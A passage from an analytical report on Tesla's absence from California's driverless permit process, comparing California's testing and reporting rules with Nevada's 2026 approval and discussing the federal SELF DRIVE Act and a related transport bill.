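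Tesla has some outside support on minimum mileage. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that California is the only state to require a specific number of test miles. It also cites statistical research that, like the rule of three, implies that 50,000 miles proves almost nothing about deaths. The thresholds also look like rough judgements about risk, since low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage.

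However, this argument does little to help Tesla. If 50,000 miles is too few to show that a car is safe, that is a reason to require other evidence as well, as California does with the safety case, rather than to require less. If the threshold is that low, meeting it also shouldn't be a serious burden.

It is very hard to believe that Tesla stayed away because it couldn't afford the test drivers. If test cars average 20 mph in city traffic, 50,000 miles takes 2,500 hours. At $50 an hour for a trained driver, wages would come to roughly $125,000. The cars, engineers and paperwork would add to this, perhaps many times over. But investors valued Tesla at about $1.5 trillion in February, and Reuters describes driverless operation in California, the country's largest car market, as central to the plans behind that valuation.

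Having to disclose test results probably deters Tesla more than having to drive the test miles. A company that tests in California has to tell the state how often its system fails, and reporters can compare its mileage with Waymo's. Tesla withheld the written accounts of its Austin crashes in 2025 and opposed quarterly reports on its Bay Area rides. A bad first year of test results could hurt the company because its share price depends so heavily on robotaxis. The reporting rules are therefore a real deterrent. But the reports exist so that the state can learn about failures before it lets a company remove the driver, so a company's dislike of them is weak evidence that the rules are too strict.

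Tesla could also point to how long approvals take. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026) records that Cruise applied on 5 November 2021 to run its paid driverless service and got an answer on 2 June 2022, about seven months later. Waymo filed its request on 12 December 2022 and waited eight months. Those waits came at the last step, after both companies had passed the California DMV's stages. The DMV sets no deadline for its decisions. Musk was therefore right when he called the process long in October 2024, although Tesla had not entered it.

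### The companies that did apply

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who has consulted for the California DMV, rejects Tesla's account. He told Reuters that Tesla was implying "they are ready and regulators are not," but that "regulators are ready, and they are not."

The permit lists support what Smith says about the regulators. In early November, six companies could test without a driver, and four had deployment permits, which let them operate outside a test programme. Most of them are much smaller than Tesla. Tensor Auto may test driverless cars in San José at up to 45 mph, day and night, including in light rain. WeRide may test them in San José and Santa Clara, but only in daytime. Reuters counted three companies with deployment permits in February, and Zoox had apparently become the fourth by November, so the department was still issuing permits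 while it brought in the new rules.

The CPUC has kept approving services as well. In August it allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz (2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow and bureaucratic but treats the recent CPUC news as progress.

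Smith's claim about Tesla, that "they are not ready", was better supported in February than it is now. Tesla had then been running cars without monitors in Austin for only five weeks, and had very few of them. By December it was operating driverless cars in several cities, so the claim would need evidence specific to California.

In Tesla's favor, California's permit process may be harder than the lists suggest, even though it is open to everyone. Only Waymo has a large driverless taxi service in the state, a dozen years after it got its first testing permit there. Several companies have passed through the early stages without building much of a business, and Cruise completed every stage and then lost its permits. But driverless cars are also hard to develop, and other companies have struggled with that in every state, so the lists can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the process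 and how much from the technology.

Tesla may have less incentive than its rivals to seek driverless permits in California, because it can already charge fares there with an employee in a Model Y. Zoox's robotaxi has no driver's seat, so Zoox can't sell rides in it anywhere in the state until it has every permit. The permits would save Tesla the driver's wages, but until it got them, it would have to run a test fleet that can't earn anything. Tesla might reasonably leave California until later and send its driverless cars to Dallas and Houston first. Regulation would partly explain that choice, but so would Tesla's preference for expanding quickly elsewhere.

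Tesla doesn't avoid strict regulators in general, either. It spent about a year and a half going through tests by the RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, to get FSD (Supervised) approved in the Netherlands.

### Nevada: what happened when Tesla applied

Nevada is a closer comparison to California than Texas is, because a robotaxi company in Nevada needs a state authority's approval before it can sell rides. Tesla applied on 5 June 2026 for a permit covering Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and asked to operate up to 5,000 cars in the first 12 months.

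Reports of how many cars Nevada allowed Tesla differ because they cover two decisions. An interim order of 27 July limited Tesla to ten cars, as Popa (2026) reported on 19 August in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*. The Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners voted on the full application on 20 August, and the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) announced that Tesla could have 5,000.

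| | Interim order, 27 July 2026 | Approval, 20 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet | 10 cars | Up to 5,000 in the first 12 months |
| Area | The Las Vegas Strip corridor | Clark County, within the operational design domain the authority approves |
| Harry Reid International Airport | No pick-ups there or within a quarter-mile without further permission | Inside the approved area, but Tesla needs permission from the county's aviation department |

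The vote was unanimous. Waymo and a company called Aviari Services won approval at the same meeting, each for up to 1,000 cars.

The figure of 5,000 is a ceiling, more than three times the size of Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet in early December by the volunteers' count. After the August vote, Tesla still had to give the authority inspection documents, proof of insurance, its fares and information about its app, and the authority would issue the permit only after its staff had checked that Tesla met the conditions. Tesla then had 120 days to begin service. The ten-car limit presumably applied in the meantime.

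Nevada approved Tesla's application 76 days after it was filed, which weakens the idea that Tesla avoids asking regulators for permission or that regulators refuse to give it. Nevada's conditions weren't trivial. The interim order required Tesla to report any crash, security incident or system failure within five working days, as well as any car that broke down on the road. It also called for "appropriate human supervision". Popa reports that Fortune considered this a step back from how Tesla was operating in Austin. The supervisor could probably be outside the car, since the same order required Tesla to tell passengers that the car was driverless. After the August approval, Tesla still needs the authority's consent to change its service area or operating limits.

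But Nevada also fits the argument that California's particular rules deterred Tesla. Tesla applied in Nevada, which does not require a set number of test miles, and could apply and be approved for paid driverless rides in a single summer. In California it would need two more permits from the DMV, 100,000 test miles and then a place in the CPUC's programme. We would need to see how California handled an application to know whether it would have delayed Tesla unreasonably.

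### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

A bill in Congress could make some of this irrelevant. The *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2026), or SELF DRIVE Act, would change NHTSA's authority over vehicles with automated driving systems. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 7390 on 5 February 2026.

Most important for Tesla, if a manufacturer had prepared a safety case that met the act's requirements, no state or city could prohibit it, "in whole or in part", from making or selling vehicles with automated driving systems or introducing them into interstate commerce. Sidley, in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, interprets this as preventing states from restricting such vehicles.

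It is less clear that California's permits would disappear. Tesla could argue that requiring 100,000 miles of local testing before anyone can use a driverless car prohibits its sale in part. California could answer that anyone may sell the car there, and that the state is regulating who operates it on public roads, as it does when it licenses human drivers. Sidley expects the act to raise complex questions about how much authority the states would keep. The CPUC's rules on carrying paying passengers would probably be the most likely to survive, because they mostly concern the taxi business rather than the car's design.

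Tesla would also have to write a safety case to get this protection. Texas, where Tesla already runs driverless cars, doesn't require one, so the federal route would be stricter in that respect. The federal route would mainly spare Tesla the test miles and the separate state decisions.

The bill made little progress in 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce advanced it on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. This must have been a subcommittee vote, since far more members voted when the full committee passed another bill in May by 48 to 1. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she said she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law.

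In May, Latta tried in the full committee to add a framework for automated vehicles to other legislation. Legis1 reports that he withdrew the amendment after the committee's leading Republican and Democrat promised to act on the subject over the summer. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, still listed the act as in committee in August, and there seems to have been no vote since.

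A second bill has more momentum but would do little for robotaxis. In May, the House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. It contains the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Federal law generally defines commercial vehicles as heavy trucks and vehicles built to carry more than eight people, so the framework would not normally cover a Model Y or a two-seat Cybercab.

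Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control the House. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, has said he won't start from scratch on the transport bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*), so the truck provisions may well return. The SELF DRIVE Act would have to be reintroduced or replaced by a new sponsor's bill, and its limits on state power would have to win over Democrats such as Dingell, who wanted a federal law but voted against this version.
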